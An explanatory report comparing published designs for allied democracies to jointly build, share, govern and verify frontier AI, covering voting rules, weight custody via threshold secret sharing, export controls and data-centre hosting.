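# Sharing and Inspecting Advanced AI Among Allied Democracies

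## What an alliance of democracies for advanced AI would look like

An alliance of democracies for advanced AI is a proposal for friendly states to build the most capable AI systems together, or share the means of building them, so that no member races ahead of the rest. No such alliance exists yet. Since 2024, several researchers and the head of one AI company have drawn up designs for it, which differ considerably on who would join, what members would hand over and whether they would submit to inspection.

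The technology at issue is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. Definitions differ in how capable the AI must be. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with the most detailed of the designs, uses a strict definition, under which AGI must do nearly every economically useful task more cheaply than the relevant people at any level of expertise. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* and describes it as a country of geniuses in a data centre.

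A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers create one in a training run, a very large calculation done on specialised chips in data centres. The chips supply computing power, or compute, and engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Developers also guard algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for getting more capability from the same compute. AI intellectual property consists of weights, algorithmic secrets, code, training data and the legal rights to use them.

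In an alliance, the leader is the member with the most advanced AI, and followers are the members behind it. A member defects when it breaks the alliance's rules to gain an advantage, for example by running a hidden project (AI development it conceals from its allies), withholding what it should share, or passing shared material to outsiders. Verification is gathering evidence to judge whether another party is keeping an agreement. Under mutual inspection, each member's inspectors may examine the others' facilities and records. A hidden project could be at a declared site, which the member has reported to its allies, or at an undeclared site, which it has not.

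### Why friends might race

There are reasons to expect an AI race among allied democracies, although most discussion concerns the United States and China. One reason is AGI's value to the first state that had it. Amodei imagines a virtual population of 100 million geniuses, of whom a government could assign 10 million each to tasks such as military strategy, making drones, and weapons research. A nation only three years behind might then be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen fighting Marines from the Second World War. Amodei has authoritarian rivals in mind, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the follower's form of government, so the same gap could open between the United States and Canada.

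AI can do AI research, so a leader whose systems improve their own successors may pull further ahead each month, and followers might not catch up as they usually do. By September 2026, Amodei judged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes an extreme case in which AI improving AI leads to a runaway intelligence explosion. If the explosion were large enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone having set one up.

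That last step is conjecture, and Forethought makes it conditional on an explosion that may not happen. But a government that sees even a fair chance of falling behind permanently has reason to hurry, and to suspect that its allies are hurrying too.

Followers also have more immediate worries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes mid-sized economies as facing a choice between dependency and weakness. A state that relies on American or Chinese systems risks having its supplier copy its data, degrade or cut off the service, keep the best models at home and dictate terms of trade. Holding back from those systems avoids these risks but leaves the state behind in industry, science and arms.

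In June 2026, US allies briefly experienced the effects of depending on American AI. According to AI Central's newsletter article *Tug-of-War*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for people who were not US nationals. The order lasted about eighteen days and applied even to citizens of allied countries.

The idea of the United States building AGI alone has had official backing in Washington. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites the 2024 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which urged a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. President Trump, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Such talk is aimed at China, but a purely national project would also leave countries such as Britain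 and Japan without AGI.

### Four designs

Four published designs would tie democracies together in AI, though not all for the same reason. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan would put frontier development into one international project with the United States as majority owner. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), a Cambridge paper that appeared online in July 2025, would make the project a partnership of governments and companies under American leadership. Amodei's June essay proposes a looser coalition with no joint project. Abecassis and colleagues would have "bridge powers" build frontier AI without the United States. By bridge powers they mean countries with substantial talent, data and computing facilities but too little scale to stay at the frontier alone.

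| | Forethought | Belfield | Amodei | Abecassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founding states; other states and large companies may buy in, China included | The US, liberal democratic allies including Taiwan, and leading AI and chip companies; no adversaries | Like-minded democracies first, then any state that meets the standards | Mid-sized AI powers, without the US or China |
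| Shared | Costs, profits and control of one project, which owns what it develops | Costs, chips, talent and energy; access to the finished models | Chips and chipmaking equipment, safety standards, defence, economic benefits | Compute, researchers, data, jointly developed intellectual property |
| Banned | Large training runs outside the project without its approval | No outright ban; the newest chips go first, perhaps only, to the project | Supply of chips to adversaries; AI-powered repression | Nothing specified |
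| Who inspects | The project oversees large outside runs; no inspectorate described | An international AI agency | Outside evaluators test companies' models; no inspection between states | Nobody specified |
| Who decides | Votes in proportion to equity, 52% for the US | The US government, after consulting the others | Each state for itself | Appointed managers under the members' oversight; no voting rule |

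### Members and what they would pool

Forethought chooses its nine founders for two reasons. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share secret intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply chain for advanced chips, which gives them bargaining power. Taiwan makes most of the world's best chips and would be an obvious tenth founder, but Forethought leaves it out to improve the chance that China might one day join. Taiwan, China, the European Union and companies worth more than a trillion dollars could all join later. Forethought concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but argues that it may be the only feasible way to get any international say over AGI.

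The name comes from Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its partners built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that AGI will probably be used more for commerce than for war or pure science, so a jointly owned utility is a closer precedent than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN. The project would therefore hire one or more existing companies to do the development work, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise attempt. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. Each founder's leadership would have access to kill switches, and the founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights if that proves technically possible. Forethought includes both measures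 to guard against the United States seizing the project once AGI exists.

Belfield proposes a similar group, which includes Taiwan and would probably include France, but takes the F-35 programme as the closest analogy. In that programme, allies shared the cost of an American-led fighter aircraft, in tiers that fixed how much technology each received and how early it took delivery. Belfield prefers this comparison to CERN because frontier AI has military uses that particle physics lacks. Allies would bring money, Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. The computing clusters would all be in the United States, and American security agencies would be in charge of protecting them. Belfield's allies would therefore have no clusters to hold on to in a dispute, whereas Forethought would give the other founders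 that option by placing half the data centres abroad.

The bridge-power blueprint makes the economic case for pooling most clearly. The cost of running a model grows with the number of people who use it, so each country can pay for its own use. The cost of training a model is the same for ten million users as for a billion, and it has to be paid all at once. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion by 2028 and the leading cluster about $20.6 billion, though they acknowledge that the underlying method is shaky. Few mid-sized countries could pay such sums repeatedly on their own, but several could together.

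Besides money, the partners are short of chips. In October 2025 the members of the G7 other than the United States had AI chips equivalent to 79,000 Nvidia H100s, against 1,079,000 in the United States. The blueprint argues that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, that new European data centres are on the way, that the partnership could bet on better methods where it cannot match scale, and that it would be useful even if it never led. The last argument seems the safest of the four. If AI is now speeding up AI research, as Amodei reports, a group starting with a fourteenth of the leader's chips has less and less time to catch up, an effect the blueprint also warns about. The partnership would also depend on American companies for most of its chips, so the US government could obstruct it, even though it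 is meant to make its members less dependent on the United States.

Members of Amodei's coalition would trade chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other, work together to deny both to adversaries, and leave AI development to each country's companies. They would harmonise safety rules so that companies faced compatible standards in every member country. They would also speed up the spread of AI's economic benefits, for instance by aligning the approval of new medicines, and defend each other with AI-built drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence. The proposal does not include sharing model weights or algorithmic secrets, so members that are behind would get the materials to catch up but would have no claim on what the leader has already developed.

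### What members would give up, and who would check

In Forethought's summary of its plan, members would ban all frontier training runs outside the project. The attached draft treaty is less strict. It would let a member train a model above a limit, initially 10^27 FLOP, if the project approved and the member accepted oversight to verify that the model was not becoming able to automate AI research in any meaningful way. This licensing rule targets the one capability that could set off an intelligence explosion. It is meant to give the project at least a short monopoly on AGI. With no competitor close behind, the project could slow down at dangerous moments, and Forethought thinks that being able to pause even for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

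States outside the project would have to accept the same limit as a condition of trade. To be "in good standing", a state must verifiably have done no training above the limit without permission, and must not have attacked members, by cyber means or otherwise. In return, it would receive a share of the profits, paid access to the project's models, trade in AI products and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate its sovereignty. States not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

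The whole arrangement depends on verification, but the draft does little to explain what "verify" and "verifiably" would mean in practice. It provides for oversight without naming inspectors, describing visits or specifying which records a member must open. Forethought wanted to find out whether a treaty of this kind could be written at all, and presents the note as work in progress, almost certainly off-base in its specifics. The gap is still large, because the members' main sacrifice is the promise not to train elsewhere, and each will want to know that the others are keeping it.

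Belfield would reach a similar monopoly by controlling supply. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips preferentially, and at some point perhaps exclusively, to the partnership. Once the partnership had trained a model and moved on to the next generation of hardware, licensed companies and agencies in member countries could take over the older chips. Private developers outside the partnership could still train models on hardware a generation behind. Belfield proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would oversee the partnership, any transfer of its models to member countries, and the bodies licensed to run them there, much as IAEA inspectors track enriched uranium sent to civilian power stations.

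Belfield also argues that a joint project produces evidence about the partners' activities as a by-product. Partners running a cluster together have to tell each other when a training run will start, how long it will last, and how much compute and which data it will use. As the shared investment grows, a partner also becomes less likely to be hiding a second project of the same size. This argument is persuasive as long as a project's capability depends on its size. Belfield acknowledges that the whole scheme rests on this assumption, and that it would lose much of its point if scaling stopped working, if better algorithms sharply cut the compute required, or if developers could spread training over many sites. A hidden project might also need a smaller budget than the partnership's if it copied the partnership's methods.

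Amodei's coalition would have less to check, because the June essay does not limit how fast or how far members may develop AI. It describes coordination among sovereign states, "with each nation retaining full authority over its own affairs", and does not provide for mutual inspection. Each government would require outside testing of powerful models in its own country, modeled on aviation safety, and regulators would learn from each other. A member could secretly build a far more capable system for its armed forces without breaking the coalition's stated rules, as long as it did not use the system for repression.

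In the September essay, Amodei goes further, asking every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and has committed Anthropic to doing so. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law prevents this. Allies could then verify that companies were keeping to those limits, and the evaluators would be well placed to do it. But the evaluators would be inside companies, so the arrangement would not cover a government's own hidden project, and it gives no state the right to inspect another.

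*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs, restrict dangerous research and track AI chips. Verification is a key part of that agreement because the parties don't trust each other. Proposals for alliances of democracies mostly assume trust, which may be a mistake for AGI, since what a rival could gain by cheating would tempt an ally too.

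### Who decides

Forethought is the only one of the four to offer a full voting rule. Countries would vote according to their ownership shares, and companies could buy shares without voting rights. The United States would hold 52%. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, a little under 2% each on average. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half of it in equal portions and half by population. Later buyers could buy the remaining 23% in stages to fund successive training runs.

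A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States decides them alone. Forethought intends this, because the core idea of its series is that other countries need real influence over only a few decisions, and that leaving daily business to the United States makes the plan more likely to win support in Washington and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy.

A few decisions need two thirds of the vote, including the choice of company to build AGI, the constraints on the values and loyalties the company trains into it, the deployment of a model, the release of weights, the exclusion of a would-be member, any amendment of the treaty, and enforcement. The United States can block any of them, because all the other holders together have 48%. It cannot pass one alone, because its 52% is 14⅔ points short. With all eight of the other founders it would have 67%, a third of a point more than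 it needs, so if it lost even one average-sized founder, it would need support from other holders.

This arithmetic assumes that every share carries a vote, and some do not. Suppose that shares held by companies and shares not yet sold carry no vote. If *n* percentage points of equity are non-voting, the American share of the votes is 52 / (100 − *n*), which reaches two thirds when *n* is 22. The portion set aside for later buyers is 23 points, so on the project's first day, before any of it is sold, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could pass major decisions alone. The same would be true if companies eventually bought nearly all of that portion. Forethought also lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, which suggests that non-members in good standing might not vote their 10% either. In that case, 12 more non-voting points would give the United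 States two thirds of the votes.

A second test in the plan's main text would prevent this by also requiring two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The United States would need the agreement of five others, and any four founders could block the decision, though on average four of them would together own only 7.5% of the project. The draft treaty omits this test and requires only two thirds of the votes. The difference should matter a great deal to allies, because without the founders' test, small members lose a veto they could use together, and their protection depends on who buys the shares.

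The two-thirds rule also does not cover some important decisions. Starting a training run does not require a two-thirds vote, although a scaling policy that members adopt by supermajority would constrain it. A powerful model could speed up research inside the project well before anyone voted to deploy it.

Belfield doubts that allies would get votes. Consensus, one vote per state, and voting by contribution each risk gridlock or an outvoted United States, so Washington would more likely make the decisions and notify and consult the others. Allies could still object or withdraw, options the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. Threatening to withdraw would be effective while the project still needs Dutch lithography machines and foreign money, but much less so after AGI exists, with every cluster on American soil.

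The United States would need reasons to accept even the limits in Forethought's plan. The plan offers it shared costs, first claim on scarce chips, and foreign researchers who might otherwise hesitate to help one country become dominant. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China, or start their own "Airbus for AGI". Forethought admits that these threats look far-fetched now, but expects them to look less so if governments come to believe that AGI is close. Belfield sees a European-led rival project as a serious source of leverage but very much a second-best choice, since East Asian allies rely on American protection. Belfield also ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one author's judgement, but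 the low feasibility ranking points to a real obstacle, because the United States would have to consent to limits on itself.

The bridge powers avoid that problem by leaving the leader out. Abecassis and colleagues don't propose a voting formula for them, but advise them to avoid slow consensus and let appointed managers run the work under the oversight of member states. Members might receive licences equally or in proportion to their contributions.

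### Leaving out the non-democracies

Amodei argues for building the coalition around democracies because AI may become the main source of military and economic power, and may make dictatorship permanent by automating surveillance and force. Anthropic adds that whoever leads in AI will shape the rules for it. Forethought argues that a group of democracies is less likely to turn into a tyranny than any one of them alone, because few democratic leaders aspire to authoritarian rule and partners who fear being disempowered will insist on checks.

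Jordan Ryan of the Toda Peace Institute argued against the idea within days of the June essay, in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). Ryan points out that a biological weapon designed with AI, or an AI system out of control, would threaten people whether or not their country belonged to the coalition. Managing such risks takes verification and legitimacy, and Ryan thinks a closed group is badly placed to supply either. It can verify only where trust already exists, which may not be where the danger is. It also asks countries to comply with rules they had no part in writing, including poor countries whose weak hospitals and cyber defences leave them among the most exposed. Ryan observes that the nuclear age also produced alliances, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's safeguards were for rivals as well as friends. Ryan would start a process in the UN General Assembly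 on verifying frontier AI, and would give a body with wider standing than any one coalition the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.

Amodei's June essay proposed expanding the coalition gradually, starting with democracies that share its values and then admitting less natural partners who meet its standards. Members would keep increasing the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out until, ideally, the whole world had joined. In September, Amodei also proposed trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express describes four levels of this coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) repeated that the United States should seek such coordination without loosening export controls, and welcomed a new US-China hotline for reporting AI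 incidents.

Whether widening the coalition meets the objection depends largely on how long it takes. The states that democracies trust least would join last, so for years the coalition would be unable to inspect the projects that worry it most. Latecomers would also have to accept rules that others had written, which is Ryan's complaint about legitimacy. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, made the same point when it likened the September proposal to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. China has an obvious interest in saying so, just as Anthropic has an interest in export controls that hold back its Chinese competitors. But Beijing also has reason to be wary of an invitation to slow down, because Amodei aims to keep the democracies' lead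 over autocracies "as large as possible", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

Ryan's alternative also has a timing problem. Negotiators spent a decade on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Ryan concludes from this case that the work should begin early, but if AGI is only a year or two away, as Amodei thinks possible, it is already too late for that. Forethought tentatively favours the smaller group because a UN-led project, though more legitimate and more likely to include China, would be harder to achieve and could deadlock in the Security Council. Forethought's plan partly addresses outsiders' concerns by offering them profits, assurances and a way to join, but the members would still decide who is in good standing, and the United States could block a favourable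 ruling.

Governments have also been forming AI groups that are not limited to democracies. Since December 2025 the US State Department has led Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the AI supply chain. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that on 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a Pax Silica declaration to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. The signers included Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies. The five proposed working groups cover matters such as supply chains, AI adoption and security, but none covers inspection. China has formed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 29 founding members. In the summer, AI Central counted Kazakhstan as the only country in both groups. Pax Silica most resembles Amodei's design in that its members protect chips together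 and keep their own rules, but they chose each other for what they can supply.

Ryan's demand for visibility "where the risks actually sit" also applies within the alliance. According to the bridge-power blueprint, about three quarters of the world's AI compute is under American control. An alliance whose members may not inspect one another could not see into Chinese data centres, and members other than the United States would have no right to inspect American ones either.

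## Sharing model weights, algorithms and chips

Because the United States controls most of the world's AI compute, its allies would depend heavily on what it chose to share. It could send an ally the weights of a frontier model, or only let the ally's citizens query the model over the internet. If relations later worsened, only an ally with the weights would still have a working model.

### What an ally could do with each kind of property

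| | What the recipient can do with it | Can the giver take it back? | How fast it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model, copy it, retrain it and strip out its safeguards, given enough chips | No | Falls behind with each new release, but keeps the abilities it had |
| Algorithmic secrets | Train its own models with less compute | No, because people remember them | Slowly, since later methods often build on earlier ones |
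| Code | Repeat or adapt the giver's training runs | No | Within months, unless someone maintains it for new chips and models |
| Training data | Train or specialise its own models | Only through a promise to delete it, which is hard to check | Slowly, apart from data on current events |
| Access through an interface | Use the model without seeing inside it | Yes, within hours | Not at all while the provider keeps updating the model |

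The last column is approximate, because everything goes stale faster when the leader is improving faster.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A government that received weights in confidence could copy them just as easily, though fewer people would have them. The giver would then control only the next version. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, note that AI systems need frequent updates to stay competitive, so a copy in a local data centre falls behind if its provider stops supplying them. This control would weaken as models became better at AI research, because an ally could use a capable enough model to develop the next one itself.

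Algorithmic secrets are most useful to an ally that already has many chips, because better algorithms let it do more with the same compute. An ally with few chips would gain more from model weights, since running a model takes far less compute than training one.

Interface access is the easiest kind of access to share and to withdraw. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the June 2026 order against the company arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic began removing access the same day. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, explains that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so its American customers lost the two models too.

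Some arrangements fall between handing over the weights and offering an interface. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes split deployment, in which some layers of a model run on the user's machines and the rest on the provider's. An ally could run part of the model at home, while the provider could still stop the service. The provider has to keep its layers secure, and the traffic between the two parts makes the model more expensive to use. Another option is hardware locking, which certifies a model to run only on particular machines.

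### How sharing could deter a cheater, or help one

Sharing is meant to reduce what a member could gain by developing AI alone. Suppose three allies of similar strength each discover one important training method a year. If they pool their discoveries, each gets three new methods a year instead of one. A member that left would go back to one a year, while the other two would still get two each. Pooling also means that no member starts far behind, so each has less reason to fear that an ally will pull permanently ahead.

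The threat of losing access to the pool deters members from leaving openly much better than it deters secret cheating. A member that stayed in the alliance but hid its own discovery would still receive the other two members' discoveries, giving it three methods to its partners' two. Its lead would be modest, and its partners could close the gap quickly if they noticed it, but proving that a member has withheld nothing is hard.

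Pooling methods also reduces the compute a member needs to train a dangerous model in secret. Suppose each of the three methods halves the compute needed for a certain dangerous model. Training it takes 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP with none of them, 3.2 × 10^27 with one, and 0.8 × 10^27 with all three. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members need permission for any training run above 10^27 FLOP. A cheater with only its own method would have to hide a run more than three times the limit, but with all three methods it could stay under the limit. Forethought would let the project adjust the limit as algorithms improve. An alliance that shared its methods would have to keep lowering it, which would bring more ordinary research under oversight.

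Shared weights would help a cheater even more directly, because the alliance's own model could do much of the hidden project's research. Whether sharing does more to deter cheating or to help it depends partly on how much of the benefit goes to whoever finishes first, a question that formal models of technology races address.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examine a similar problem between rivals in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They argue that a country leading in AI may refuse to cooperate even on safety research, because the results could help a follower catch up. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour. Bucknall and colleagues consider research on verification methods and shared protocols better suited to cooperation.

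One precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Allies could likewise share only what makes AI safer or easier to inspect. This would give a cheater little to exploit, but it would also leave followers nearly as far behind as before, so they would have almost as much to gain from a project of their own.

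### Split custody of weights

Forethought proposes holding model weights jointly, which is a compromise between giving them to every member and leaving them with the United States. Each of the nine founders would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of the founders (six) would have to agree to decrypt them.

Threshold secret sharing, a technique that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, could enforce this rule. It would be easier to apply to the encryption key than to the weights, because in Shamir's method each share is as large as the secret itself. The process would go roughly like this:

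1. When training ends, the project encrypts the weights with a random key. The encrypted file is useless without the key, so every founder can store a full copy.
2. A computer turns the key into nine shares, sends one to each founder and erases the key.
3. When the founders vote to use the model, those in favour send their shares to a secure machine.
4. After the sixth share arrives, the machine reconstructs the key and decrypts the weights. It cannot do so with five.

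In a simple example, three members hold shares of a key, and any two of them can recover it. The key is 7. The computer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 4*x*. It gives the first member the point (1, 11), the second (2, 15) and the third (3, 19). Any two points determine the line, and its value at *x* = 0 is the key. The first and third members, for example, find a slope of (19 − 11) / 2 = 4 and a key of 11 − 4 = 7. A member with only one point learns almost nothing about the key, because lines with many different values at *x* = 0 pass through that point. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one share gives no information about the key.

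For six of nine, the computer replaces the line with a curve that has six unknown numbers:

*f*(*x*) = *K* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *K* is the key, and the computer chooses the five *a*'s at random. The first founder receives *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on up to *f*(9). Six shares give six equations, enough to solve for *K*. With five shares, every value of *K* remains equally possible. The founders could lose three shares and still recover the key, and any four of them could block its release by refusing to take part.

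However, equal shares would not match Forethought's voting rules, which let the United States block a release. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 exclude the United States, and any of those could decrypt the weights against its wishes. The United States would be very unlikely to accept that. One solution is to encrypt the weights twice, give the United States the whole of one key, and split the other so that any five of the remaining eight founders can recover it. Decryption would then require the United States and at least five other founders.

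A second problem is that the computer making the shares briefly holds the whole key, and whoever controls that computer could keep it. Members can avoid this by generating the key together, so that it never exists in one place. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) includes a working example, in which three sites fit a small statistical model to their combined data and no site could decrypt the results alone. Every coefficient matched the unencrypted calculation to within 1.73 × 10^−12. All three sites had to take part, so each had a veto and one lost key would have locked everyone out. An alliance of nine would probably want a rule under which any six members are enough, so that it could tolerate a few refusals or lost keys.

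The larger weakness is that, with ordinary methods, a computer has to decrypt a model's weights to run it. Whoever controls that computer may be able to copy the weights. The alliance would presumably want to use AGI every day, in many data centres, half of them on American soil. A locked file would offer little protection while working copies were running elsewhere. Forethought's kill switches could shut down the chips in those data centres but not recover weights that someone had already taken.

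In principle, homomorphic encryption avoids the problem by letting a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted. But as of August 2026 it was practical only for very small models, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) instead proposes that many participants train and run a model together, each handling only part of it. The parts keep changing in step with each other, so the current parts work together, but a part copied today does not fit one copied last week. A thief would have to collect all of them at once. The method assumes that running the model takes much more compute than any one participant has. An alliance in which the United States hosted half the compute would come close to breaking that assumption.

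Split custody also starts too late to prevent some kinds of cheating. During training, the weights are on the developer's machines for weeks or months, and engineers regularly save copies in case of a fault. A dishonest host could keep one. Even if every copy were secured, the people who built the model would still know how to build it, and a state with their help and enough chips could train another. That state would need time and money for a second training run, so split custody could still be worthwhile if the delay gave the other members several months to respond.

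Every scheme of this kind relies on ordinary security as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping weights in a few data centres, with security that another party can verify, but warns that security able to withstand the most capable states could take many years to build. Keeping weights in few places conflicts with Forethought's plan to spread data centres among the founders, since each site that runs the model is another place it could be stolen from.

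### What companies own

Governments could not share most of this property today, because it belongs to private companies. The simplest way for a state to acquire it is by contract. In Forethought's draft treaty, the international project would own the models and other intellectual property from its own work, and transferring those rights to a company would take a two-thirds vote. But the draft does not cover the years of methods, code and data that the company hired to build AGI would bring with it. American defence contracts face a similar problem, and under them the government's rights in technical data depend largely on who paid for the development. If a company developed something at its own expense, as is the case for most frontier AI, the government usually may not pass it on freely. An alliance would therefore have to negotiate for the rights it needed.

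Trade-secret law makes companies cautious about agreeing to share their methods. American law protects a secret only while its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it. A company can show its methods to an ally under a confidentiality agreement and keep this protection, but if the ally leaks them, the company can only sue for damages or try to stop further use. The federal Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for officials to disclose, without legal authority, trade secrets that companies reveal to regulators. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for which the government must pay if it takes them. Congress could authorise sharing, but the compensation might be enormous.

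Export controls can stop a company from sharing but cannot force it to share. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic applied even to the company's foreign employees in the United States. A joint project under such an order could immediately lose its British and Japanese researchers. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5.

It's unclear whether the order was lawful. Commerce relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. According to Mondaq, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A pending bill in Congress would give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that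 it did not already have it. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

In November 2026 the United States formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that this removed the specific export control on model weights. The written rules now give American companies more freedom to send weights to allies. But Commerce could send another letter like the one in June, so an ally would be unwise to count on that freedom.

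Some allies also have strict data localisation laws, which make joint training harder by requiring certain data to remain in the country. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* ranks such rules among the main sources of friction in allied AI work. These laws are partly a response to the fear, which also motivates the bridge-power proposal, that the United States might cut off access to its AI systems to win a diplomatic dispute.

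### Sharing chips and data centres

Hardware is easier to share than secrets because a government can count chips, see where they are and decline to sell more. Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, therefore concentrates on minerals, chips, energy and data centres. It began in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration by the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the European Union joined in June. By September the group had 24 signatories, according to Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026). The US State Department has announced a $250 million fund to support it, and the main project is a planned 4,000-acre industrial zone in the Philippines.

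The group is more concerned with keeping technology from outsiders than with sharing it among members. Its November declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, includes software and knowledge among the "sensitive technologies" that members should protect from theft and illicit transfer. Members recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but do not commit to providing it. In a briefing quoted by Mother Jones, Jacob Helberg, the American official who created the group, described the aim as making "America the arsenal of AI in this century". Under that approach, other members could get data centres and investment but would have no claim on the models.

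Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the United States should spread data centres across a loose coalition of democracies, without a formal international organisation. In 2025 the country had about 75% of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, against 14% in China and less than 5% in the European Union. They doubt that it can keep expanding at home fast enough to meet demand. By 2030, AI data centres may draw more than 100 gigawatts worldwide, while the American grid added only about 50 gigawatts of steady generating capacity between 2000 and 2023. Local opposition to data centres is also growing. Among possible partners, Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has cool weather and renewable energy, and Australia has sun.

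The Gulf states can build quickly too, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn against relying on them. These states together produced a little over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of American output. They also have close ties to China, and in March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

The main obstacle for allies building data centres is delay. The Carnegie paper models the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In the United States, a one-year delay would cost about $550 million, or 5.5% of the project's lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks would cost $338 million. A typical project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and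 42 in Germany. The results depend on contestable assumptions, including that a data centre earns the same revenue wherever it is, and much of the industry's data is secret. According to the paper, the ranking of countries is more reliable than the exact figures.

These timelines are a serious problem for an alliance that wants to use data centres to counterbalance the United States. A German project approved in December 2026 would start operating around June 2030, and a British one around October 2029. If AGI arrives in a year or two, as Amodei thinks possible, the followers' bargaining power will depend almost entirely on data centres that already exist or are under construction, and they have few of these. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves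 Anthropic.

### What hosting gives a follower

A host government can tax a data centre, require its owner to work with local companies, and enforce rules on where data goes. It can also send officials into the building, which it cannot do if the data centre is abroad. In a serious dispute, it could cut the power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this influence to that of oil exporters, and think that a country or bloc hosting even a single-digit share of the world's supply could do real harm if it credibly threatened to take that share offline. This seems right while chips are scarce, because the owner would have little spare capacity elsewhere.

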